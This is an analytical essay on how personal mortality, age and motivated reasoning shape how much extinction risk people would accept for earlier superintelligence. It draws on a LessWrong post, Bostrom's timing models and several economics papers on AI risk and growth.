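# Personal Mortality and Motivated Reasoning About High-Risk Bets on AI

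## The bet on superintelligence and the two ways a short life can affect it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including medical research. If it works as its makers intend, it might cure the diseases of old age, and perhaps ageing itself. If it doesn't work as intended, it might kill everyone. Someone who expects to die within thirty years anyway, or within three, may conclude that the gamble is worth taking. Whether that conclusion is sound depends partly on what they have to gain and lose, and partly on how honestly they have judged the odds.

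In November 2023, a user called "disturbance" posted *Saying the quiet part out loud* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The post begins with what the user calls the Statement. The user wants to balance caution and recklessness in developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at least as generally competent as a person), so that it arrives "in the last possible moment" that still keeps the user and those close to them from dying.

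On these terms, a year of delay is welcome if it makes AI safer and none of the people close to the author die during it. But the right amount of recklessness is above zero, and how far above depends on how long those people can expect to live, so a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old who both accept the Statement want AI on different dates. An open political settlement would have to set a cut-off, with some people living indefinitely and others dying just before it, and the author could not see how anyone would fairly compensate the second group. The author also worried that governments, academics and the public were all turning towards a pause in late 2023, and that they might already be becoming too cautious for a person with these aims.

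### Why people rarely say it

In several years on the edge of the rationalist community, the loose movement around LessWrong, the author had never met anyone who voiced the Statement or found a thread that discussed it. The author attributes this silence to social disapproval. When the author raised the idea at meetups, people seemed to react with suspicion or hostility, as though it were sociopathic, though the author acknowledges possibly misreading them. If voicing the Statement draws that reaction, many people may believe it and keep quiet.

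Some people might hold this view without knowing it. The author suggests that the disagreement between people who want to pause AI and people who want to speed it up could come partly from how badly each side wants to live to see the results, even though both sincerely give other reasons. As a point against this, the author notes that accelerationists mostly write under pseudonyms, so they have little reputation to protect by hiding a selfish motive.

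It is hard to infer much from the lack of threads, since it could mean either that the view is rare or that it is common but people hide it. The author has no idea how plausible it is that a majority secretly holds the view. Comments would undercount supporters for the same reason that conversation does, so the author attached an anonymous poll. Several commenters still agreed, one of them "as strongly as I can agree with anything", while another found the Statement perverse and was astonished at how many seemed to share it. So some people do hold the view, but we can't tell from the responses how common it is, because people who answer a post with that title on that forum don't represent any wider population.

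### The hope and the fear

Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, gave a current version of the hope at the WSJ Tech event on 4 November 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), he expected "real significant strides" in curing disease over the next 12 to 18 months and said "death becoming a choice" was possible. *IA poderá 'tornar a morte uma escolha', prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas, adds that he thinks the second will take longer than the first. That gap may be what matters most to a bettor of 85, who could live to see the first but not the second. TechSpot's reporter was unimpressed, noting that the president of OpenAI will always praise AI and that people have promised breakthroughs in the next year or so ever since ChatGPT came out.

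Brockman was describing what AI might do for people. His reported remarks are evidence of that hope, but not of who would take the bet. He did not offer in them to trade a risk of extinction for a longer life, and other things he has written suggest that he would not. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI but also for choosing to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

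The fear is that developers will fail to give a superintelligent system the aims they intended, and that nobody will be able to stop it once it pursues other aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, state their forecast in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others think the danger is real but much smaller. The catastrophe probability, which people in the field often write as p(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. There is no settled way to measure it. One commenter on the LessWrong post put it at 30%, down from a peak of 70% about two years earlier. Another was highly confident that AGI in the near future would kill everyone.

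### Whose lives count

Self-interest means a person's own welfare, or how well their life goes for them. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes theories that identify it with getting what one wants, theories that identify it with goods such as knowledge whether or not one wants them, and theories that combine the two. The choice among these theories makes little difference to the bet on superintelligence, because death stops a person from gaining any more of these things.

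The LessWrong post calls the Statement internally consistent and classes it as rational egoism, the position that people ought to do whatever best serves their self-interest, because it does so. The label fits only loosely, since a wish that one's parents should not die is a wish for somebody else's welfare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count such wishes as self-regarding. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" is a closer match. It holds that people in practice act unselfishly only rarely, and then typically when a small sacrifice brings others a large gain, or when it helps family, friends or a favourite cause. The post similarly says that the Statement agrees with folk morality and with how most people visibly rank those near them above strangers. That may be true, but it would not follow that people are right to do so, and consistency alone does little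 to support an ethical view.

Someone who looks beyond self-interest still has to decide who else counts. On the person-affecting view, we should count only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, gives Jan Narveson's slogan for this view: "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On the impersonal view, we should also count people whose existence depends on our choice, so the loss from human extinction also includes every good life that would have come later.

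The Statement conflicts with the impersonal view, as its author concedes. It also differs from the person-affecting view, which Bostrom (2026) adopts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when he argues that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. That view covers everyone alive, so a stranger's six-year-old, with some eighty years to lose, matters as much as the person who wants the bet.

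### What a short life does to the stakes

Suppose Ines is 70 and can expect to live 14 more years. She doubts how much even superb medicine could do at her age, so she values a success at 20 years of life like her present one. For now, this example ignores other people and the option of waiting. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, taking the bet is worth (1 − *p*) × 20 years to her and refusing it is worth 14. Her break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options are worth the same to her, is therefore 30%.

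Now a doctor finds an illness that will kill Ines in 4 years unless superintelligence produces a cure. Refusing the bet is worth 4 years and a success is still worth 20, so her break-even risk rises to 80%. It makes sense for her to risk more because she has less to lose, even though her view of AI hasn't changed. Growing old has the same effect, though less dramatically.

These are changes in preferences, in a broad sense that includes both what a person cares about and how much they have at stake. Indifference to later generations is also a preference in this sense. If Ines cared about the people who would live after her, their loss would count against the bet and lower her break-even risk. One can object that she has no right to risk eight billion other lives for her own. That may well be decisive, but it is an objection to her values, not to her reasoning, which is sound.

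### What a short life does to the estimate

Her diagnosis, however, is not evidence about whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone, because her heart condition does not affect whether engineers will learn to control such systems. If she lowers her estimate of the probability of catastrophe after the diagnosis without learning anything new about AI, something other than evidence has changed her estimate. The diagnosis is also not evidence about when a cure will arrive, though it does bear on whether she will still be alive then.

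It has probably been moved by motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants and not only by the evidence. In wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning that psychologists have studied in experiments, wanting an outcome raises its estimated probability. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) describes how preferences affect which evidence people gather, how they process arguments and what they remember, leaving them with "biased beliefs that feel objective". Ziva Kunda's review of the evidence, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), found that people are more likely to arrive at conclusions they want to arrive at, but cannot believe just anything. They presumably have more room than usual to believe what they want on a question where informed people's answers run from a few per cent to near certainty.

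Paul is also 70. Like Ines before her diagnosis, he expects to live 14 more years and values a success at 20 years, so his break-even risk is also 30%. Ines reads the arguments on both sides with equal care, estimates a 20% probability of catastrophe, and accepts the bet. Paul's first estimate is 40%, which is within the range of honest disagreement. At that risk, the bet is worth 12 years to him and refusing is worth 14, so he ought to refuse, and he hates that. He rereads the pessimistic papers looking for weak steps and finds some, as people usually can when they look. He never checks the reassuring papers in the same way. A month later his estimate has also fallen to 20%, and he accepts the bet.

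The two of them are the same age and equally selfish, and they would give much the same reasons. But Paul has taken a bet that was bad by his own selfish standard at 40%, the only estimate he made before his wish influenced his reasoning. His later estimate of 20% may still turn out to be closer to the truth. If so, he was lucky, because he would have looked for the flaws whatever the truth was.

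*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats motivated beliefs as the result of a trade-off, usually unconscious, between accuracy and desirability. People feel pleasure or dread now about what they expect later, and the paper's examples include "eternal life or nothingness". A rosier belief makes the present easier to live in, but it can do harm when a decision depends on it. Bénabou and Tirole point out that many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, refuse a free and accurate test for it. On this account the temptation should be strong with AI, because for nearly everyone a mistaken belief would do very little harm. Paul's opinion will not decide whether a company launches superintelligence, but it can comfort him every evening. For the few people whose opinion might decide it, a mistake would do far more harm, though mostly to others. Intelligence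 offers little protection. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which the people who scored highest on numeracy and reflection were less prone than others to self-serving rationalisation on neutral questions but more prone to it on ideologically charged ones.

One of the Statement's firmest supporters described feeling this temptation. In a comment on the LessWrong post, the supporter said that holding such values was very hard on one's epistemics, meaning one's habits of forming beliefs. The commenter said it would be so nice to hear of a plan for controlling AI that did not sound doomed, and that some of the plans might have looked fine to someone slightly worse at spotting problems. The commenter reported never having given in so far. This is one person's account of a temptation, and it cannot show how often people give in, especially if Epley and Gilovich are right that the resulting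 conclusions feel objective.

Wishful thinking can distort estimates of the size and date of the benefit, as well as the probability of catastrophe. Faith in coming cures already seems to influence people's attitudes to their health in opposite ways. The futurist Peter Diamandis, quoted by TechSpot, advises people not to die "from something stupid" before 2030, when he expects medicine to start adding years of life faster than they pass. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, claims that many AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are so sure that AI will cure cancer. His claim is hearsay, and he offered it as an example of mass delusion.

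A person who wants to take the bet has a motive to dismiss the alternatives, because the bet looks better when they look hopeless. The supporter who felt the temptation thought the chance of greatly extending the lives of people now living without relying on AI was negligible at most. A doctor in the same discussion, who put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, was about 70% confident that medicine had a chance of outpacing ageing within twenty years without superhuman AI, and for that reason could not fully endorse speeding AI up. The post's author gave cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, a few per cent chance of working, while a critic thought the odds were decent and considered it the better bet for someone who wants to live. These estimates have little evidence behind them, and any of them could be honest, but they strongly affect how attractive the bet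 looks. One commenter, who expected near-term AGI to kill everyone, fully agreed with the Statement and supported a pause in order to get a few more years of life.

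## How much risk a longer life would justify if the choice were now or never

Ines had a break-even risk of 30% because she expected success to give her only 20 years of life instead of 14. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes a much larger gain. His 2026 working paper begins with a go/no-go model, in which humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. (He subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73.) With it, he supposes, rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced only that risk would live another 1,400 years on average.

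Suppose the launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*. Life expectancy is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. Even a launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 70. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject either the 1,400-year figure or the rule of maximising life expectancy, and there are reasonable grounds for doubting both.

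### The general condition

The general version uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance that a person alive now dies within the next year. If the hazard stays constant at *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years, so 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5%. Bostrom writes *m*₀ for the hazard without superintelligence and *m*₁ for the hazard after a successful launch. He also gives each year of life a quality weight, *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. Refusing is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch is the better choice if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to:

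*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of the extra life matters a lot more. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be harder to stop than cancer, the break-even risk is 33%, or 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

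Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and because he ignores stranger possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. They are conservative about how long people could live, but the model also assumes that if a launch doesn't kill everyone, everybody gets the long life immediately, which isn't conservative.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

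Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which several writers have used, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive will die if nothing changes. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. Whether to have it depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they care about later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available if they wait.

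He is right about the baseline, and the Russian roulette comparison hides it. But a heart surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died in surgery and how long the others lived. No such record exists for superintelligence, because nobody has launched one before. The surgery analogy also fits Ines after her diagnosis better than it fits a healthy 30-year-old, who is not months from death. And a launch would risk other people's lives without their consent, unlike an operation that the patient agrees to and that endangers nobody else.

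Bostrom warns that his model leaves out future people and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the version he posted online, he also advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and stresses that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the online version he writes that it "becomes plausible". The weaker wording seems right, because the answer depends so much on the inputs. Later in the paper, he also drops the now-or-never choice and allows humanity to wait for safer systems.

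### Age, impatience and doubt

With a prize of 1,400 years, the number of years a person has left makes almost no difference to their break-even risk, because it is so small by comparison. Ines's break-even risk would be 99.0% before her diagnosis, with 14 years left, and 99.7% after it, with 4 years left. For a person with 60 years left, it would be 96%.

Time discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it comes, lowers the break-even risk. Bostrom considers only pure time preference, or caring less about something just because it is further off, since the hazards already cover the risk of dying first. In the formula, a discount rate works like an extra hazard that applies whether or not the launch happens, so a rate of 3% a year adds 0.03 to both *m*₀ and *m*₁. The 40 years without AI are then worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years are worth only about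 33. Living forever would be worth barely more than that, because at that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

The other doubtful assumption is that success brings the long life. Even if people survive the launch, superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or stop it too slowly, or stop it only for people who can pay. Suppose that a launch that doesn't kill everyone has a 10% chance of giving people the 1,400 years, and that otherwise they die when they would have died anyway.

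The table applies the formula to people with 9, 40 and 60 years left, assuming constant hazards and no change in quality of life. The 97% figure is Bostrom's, and the others are new calculations.

| Years left without AI | Long life certain, no discounting | Long life certain, 3% discounting | 10% chance of long life, no discounting | 10% chance of long life, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
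| 9 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 26% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 77% | 7% |
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 69% | 5% |

Discounting and doubt each lower the break-even risk, and together they lower it a lot. They also make age matter again. In the last column, the person with 9 years left can reasonably accept about five times as much risk as the person with 60.

The discounted figures are probably too high for younger people, because real hazards aren't constant. A 40-year-old is very unlikely to die this year and very likely to die in the 2070s or 2080s, so the next few decades are safer than a constant hazard implies. Discounting also gives those decades the most weight. At a 3% discount rate, someone who knew they would live exactly 40 more years without AI would have a break-even risk of about 28%, compared with 44% under a constant hazard. For 60 years it would be about 15%, and for 9 years it would hardly change,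 at 76%. Real people's break-even risks are somewhere between the constant-hazard and fixed-lifespan figures.

Delay matters more to older people. If the long life is certain but the cures arrive ten years after the launch, the risk it would justify at 3% discounting falls from 78% to 47% for the person with 9 years left, who will quite likely die before the cures arrive. For the person with 40 years left, it falls from 44% to 31%.

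### Which beliefs are worth bending

Someone who doesn't discount the future and is sure of the 1,400 years has little need for wishful thinking, because their break-even risk is so high that they can accept the bet on almost any estimate short of certain doom. Wishful thinking is useful to someone whose unbiased estimate of the risk is slightly above their break-even point.

Suppose a person has 40 years left, discounts at 3%, estimates a 20% probability of catastrophe and sees a 10% chance that success would bring the long life. Their break-even risk is 7%, so they should refuse the bet. They could talk themselves into accepting it either by cutting their estimate of the catastrophe probability by two thirds or by raising their estimate of the chance of the long life from 10% to 32%. The second may well be easier, because people who would challenge a suspiciously low probability of catastrophe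 may not think to challenge optimism about medicine, which sounds harmless.

Shifting both beliefs is easier still. If the person lowers the catastrophe probability to 10%, they need only a 14% chance of the long life. Neither number would look strange to anyone else, and the person could defend each separately without noticing that both errors favour the same conclusion.

A person who discounts future years and wants to justify the launch also has reason to overestimate the quality of life after it. If the long life is certain, believing that later years will be twice as good raises the 40-year break-even risk from 44% to 72%. Exaggerating the length of the long life would barely help, because at a 3% discount rate even immortality raises the break-even risk only to 45%.

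The bet is much easier to justify for a person with 9 years left. At the same 20% probability of catastrophe, a 7% chance of the long life is enough, so the honest estimate of 10% already justifies it. The very old may well feel the strongest wish to believe, but if they are as selfish and impatient as this arithmetic assumes, they often don't need to believe anything false. The discount rate is a preference, so a person who discovers that they care about the distant future after all has not made a factual error. The discovery would still be suspicious if it came just when they needed it to justify the bet.

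### When extra years count for less

So far a life of 1,400 years has counted as exactly 35 times as valuable as a life of 40, before discounting. Most people probably don't value extra years that way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately, even though the flip doesn't change their expected remaining lifespan.

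He allows for this with a utility function, which converts an amount of life into how much a person values it. In his main version, the value of *x* years (discounted and adjusted for quality) is proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures how quickly further years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. He takes a typical value of 0.26 from research in health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives. With a γ of 0.26, the 1,400-year life is about 14 times as valuable as the 40-year one.

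That lowers the break-even risk in the 40-year case from 97% to 93% without discounting, and from 44% to 35% with discounting at 3%. It makes a person somewhat more cautious, but much less so than doubt about the long life does. Bostrom concludes something similar from his tables on how long to wait, where even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the overall picture.

A curvature of 0.26 may be too low. A person with that curvature would turn down the coin flip but still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a doubled lifespan, and many people would surely refuse that too. The underlying studies asked how people value the duration of life, presumably over ordinary human spans, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for centuries. The answer changes more if the curve flattens out completely at some point. For someone with 40 years left who values each of the next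 hundred years equally and places no value on any after that, the break-even risk is 60%, even without discounting.

### Why wealth buys less risk than survival does

People might also accept the risk to become rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much danger economic growth could justify. In his models, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare makes the choice, rather than a self-interested individual, but the arithmetic is similar.

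In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are "completely made up". The planner keeps the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today the ratio is about six, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they would lose more by dying.

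How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption is worth the same however rich people are. In that case the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility.

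The big difference between coefficients of 1 and 2 arises because utility is bounded when the coefficient is above 1, so no amount of money can raise it past a certain ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's figures, the life of an average American today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth would therefore add only a sixth to that person's utility, while death would take away all of it. If incomes would otherwise stand still, such a person should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death in return for infinite wealth. The tolerated risk in Jones's fuller model is only half that, about 7%, because ordinary growth would have delivered part of the gain anyway.

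In that fuller model, everyone faces a single risk when AI arrives. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and does nothing else, the planner tolerates a 4.9% chance of extinction at a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% at a coefficient of 3. If AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the tolerated risks rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Jones described this change as going "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more" in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

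Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". An extra year of life isn't subject to the limit on what money can do, because it is another year of enjoying whatever one has. The 25% follows from the discounted version of Bostrom's condition. Jones uses an effective discount rate of 1%, so if wealth is ignored, halving the death rate justifies a risk of 1 − (0.5% + 1%)/(1% + 1%), or 25%. At a coefficient of 3, all the extra wealth from 10% growth therefore adds only one and a half percentage points. The two papers' apparent disagreement about how much risk is tolerable comes mostly from how much extra life each assumes is possible.

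Jones gives everyone the same 1% hazard. A person with 9 years left has a hazard of about 11% and, by the same formula, would tolerate a 46% risk in return for halving that hazard. So even this modest medical success would be worth far more to the old, if it came in time.

### Two much lower figures

Some estimates are far below all of these. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider a planner who weighs faster growth against extinction. With growth of 30% a year, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, which they regard as realistic, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. The limit falls to about 0.001% at a risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

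Their main calculations include no gain in longevity, which explains part of the gap. They acknowledge that a lower death rate would favour the gamble under any choice of parameters. If a person discounts the future at 3% and AI would halve their death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in Jones's model, the lower death rate alone would justify a risk of about 12%, regardless of how the person valued money.

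The rest of the gap seems to come from the choice of zero point for utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is just enough to keep a person alive, and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Working backwards from their published limits gives a multiple of about 47,000 at all three levels of risk aversion. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that a person who spends $40,000 a year could survive on less than a dollar a year. In such a model, people's utility is already so close to its ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth over 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Lowering the multiple until the ratio is six raises the 0.28% to about 16%.

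The 0.28% figure is therefore poor evidence that a cautious person should refuse nearly any risk. Their case for spending more on safety is stronger, because it also holds under log utility, where the starting point matters much less. Under log utility, with growth of 30% and a 3% discount rate, the planner would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

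Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He confesses that his own might be as high as 0.02. This is close to the 1.9% that Jones's more cautious planner accepts for growth alone, but the resemblance is a coincidence. Aaronson's figure is the risk he might accept to satisfy curiosity, so it doesn't show what he would risk to live longer.

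## How the value of one year sooner or later changes with age

Most decisions about AI change when superintelligence arrives rather than settle whether it comes now or never. A government may delay it by months or years by taxing data centres or making developers wait for safety tests, or may bring it forward by subsidising chips. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. The 97% break-even risk from Bostrom's now-or-never model is therefore no guide to how much risk a person should accept to have superintelligence one year earlier.

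### The price of a year

Take a purely selfish person who wants to reach the long life that a successful launch would bring. The launch is due in a year, and it will kill everyone with probability *p*. Before then, the person may die of something else, with a probability equal to their mortality hazard, *h*. Their chance of reaching the long life is therefore (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*). If the launch happens today instead, the person can't die while waiting, but developers have had less time for safety work, so the catastrophe probability is higher by some amount *a*. The person's chance is then 1 − *p* − *a*. The two chances are equal when:

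*a* = *h* × (1 − *p*)

So launching one year sooner is worth roughly a person's risk of dying in that year. The factor 1 − *p* accounts for the chance that someone who dies while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

The American rows in the table use the 2024 death rates from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). The world average comes from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, among about 8.2 billion people. The catastrophe probability in the third column is 20%.

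| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Added risk worth accepting to launch a year sooner | Risk at which to stop waiting, if safety work cuts it by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aged 30 | 0.13% | 0.10 points | 0.5% |
| American aged 60 | 0.88% | 0.70 points | 7% |
| American aged 80 | 4.6% | 3.7 points | 30% |
| World average | 0.76% | 0.61 points | 6% |
| Constant hazard, 40 years left | 2.5% | 2.0 points | 19% |

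The last column follows from the same comparison. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year when the risk is 20% lowers it by about 2 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the 60-year-old, who would accept only 0.7 points of added risk to avoid the delay, but not for the 80-year-old, who would accept 3.7.

Sex also matters, mostly among the young. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, a 30-year-old man is more than twice as likely to die within the year as a woman of the same age, so he should accept 0.17 points of extra risk to launch a year sooner and she should accept 0.07. Illness matters far more than age or sex. After her diagnosis, Ines has 4 years left and a hazard of about 25%. If a successful launch could cure her and give her the long life, launching a year sooner would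 be worth 20 points of extra risk to her. She would accept a 40% risk today rather than a 20% risk next year.

The rule assigns no value to the year spent waiting, which is nearly correct if success brings 1,400 years. If success brings only another 50 years whenever it comes, one more year of ordinary life is worth 2 points of risk, which must be subtracted from every figure in the third column. The 80-year-old would then accept 1.7 points of added risk to launch a year sooner. The 60-year-old would rather wait even if waiting made the launch no safer. So a healthy 60-year-old has a selfish reason to hurry only if they expect success to bring an enormous number of years.

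Discounting at 3% a year, with a catastrophe probability of 20%, lowers the added risk a person would accept to launch a year sooner by another 0.6 percentage points, because waiting also postpones a possible death in the launch. That leaves the 60-year-old almost indifferent to launching a year sooner, even with 1,400 years to gain. But Bostrom points out that the effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. If it is twice as good, the 30-year-old would accept about 1 percentage point of added risk, the 60-year-old 1.6 and the 80-year-old 4.6. Most of the 30-year-old's hurry then comes from impatience for a better life, and hardly any from the danger of dying before the launch.

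### How long to wait

Bostrom turns the same trade-off into a launch date. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and safety work removes a fraction *g* of what remains each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and with *m*₀ and *m*₁ again standing for the hazards before and after a successful launch, the best delay without discounting is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

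With his hazards and a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a delay of 1.7 years if safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year. The delay grows to 3.9 years at a 50% annual reduction and 9.4 years at 10%, then shrinks to 8.8 years at 5% and zero at 2%. Very fast progress keeps the delay short because most of the risk is soon gone. Very slow progress also shortens it, because waiting removes too little risk. At 2%, the first year removes one percentage point of risk, which is outweighed by his chance of dying during that year. A lower starting risk shortens these delays, and from 20% the longest is about three years.

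In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that under some of Bostrom's settings, an immediate launch comes out best even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. In the undiscounted timing model, this happens only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk a year, which makes waiting practically useless. His stronger objection is that most people, if asked to accept such a risk for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question mad. The model includes how long and how well they would live, but leaves out most of what else they might want.

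Here, as in the now-or-never model, Bostrom's constant hazard of 2.5% a year overstates the risk of dying in the next few years. About 0.76% of the world's people die each year, less than a third of that rate. By the American life table, a 30-year-old has a 1.6% chance of dying within ten years, but a constant hazard with the same life expectancy would make it 18%.

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the formula recommends a delay of about eight months. But at the world's actual death rate, people alive today would do better to wait several years, until the risk had fallen well below 10%, even after accounting for the rise in their own risk of dying as they aged.

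### A pause at the end

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI is technically possible and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Before AGI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes that progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, close to its pre-AGI pace for several years, and very slow after that.

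In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI is possible. It can even make sense to speed up the stage before the pause, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for speeding up depends heavily on the assumption that safety work goes much faster once the real system exists. Nobody has observed that yet, and a developer who hurried towards AGI and found no such speedup would have given up safety without getting the expected benefit.

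The pause should appeal to people of all ages, though older and younger people would disagree about when to end it. If the risk is 20% and falling at a rate of 70% a year, one month of waiting removes almost 2 percentage points. An 80-year-old has about a 0.4% chance of dying in that month, which offsets about 0.3 points of that gain.

Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a good reason to keep waiting. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance. This plan helps only if the people in charge would delay a launch after bad results.

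All of this assumes that delay makes the launch safer, but a badly run pause might not. Bostrom worries that development could move to less scrupulous companies or states, or that computing power could accumulate during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months.

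### Whether the old should get the earlier date

Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He then argues for an earlier date for everyone on prioritarian grounds, which give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. These people have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

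It is less clear that old people are worse off merely because they are old, since they have fewer years ahead but more behind them. Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. He suggests that people around 80 in wealthy countries may be the worst off by that measure, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. That progress would have to be considerable, because at the death rates Arias and colleagues report, an American aged 80 can expect to live to 89, while a newborn can expect to live to 79.

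He also considers the "full cup" view, on which about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. If that is right, old people have almost nothing to gain from a longer life, and an early launch mainly endangers young people who haven't had their seventy years. The best launch date would then be significantly later.

He replies that old age looks like a natural stopping point because it now brings pain, loneliness and failing abilities, all of which superintelligence is supposed to remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

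That is a good answer to anyone who thinks more life would be worthless to an 80-year-old, but it doesn't answer someone who accepts that the 80-year-old would benefit greatly and thinks it unfair to endanger a child who has lived only six years for that benefit. Bostrom notes that this concern with fairness is a separate view, and it is probably what many people mean when they say that someone has had "a good innings".

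### A 55-year-old and a 10-year-old

The conflict is clear if a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a launch in 70 years has a 1% chance. A selfish 55-year-old will almost certainly be dead in 70 years, so the later launch makes almost no difference to them. If they wait, they can expect to live another 27.7 years, the average for an American of 55. Launching today is better for them if success would give them more than about 55 further years, since they have only a 50% chance of getting those years.

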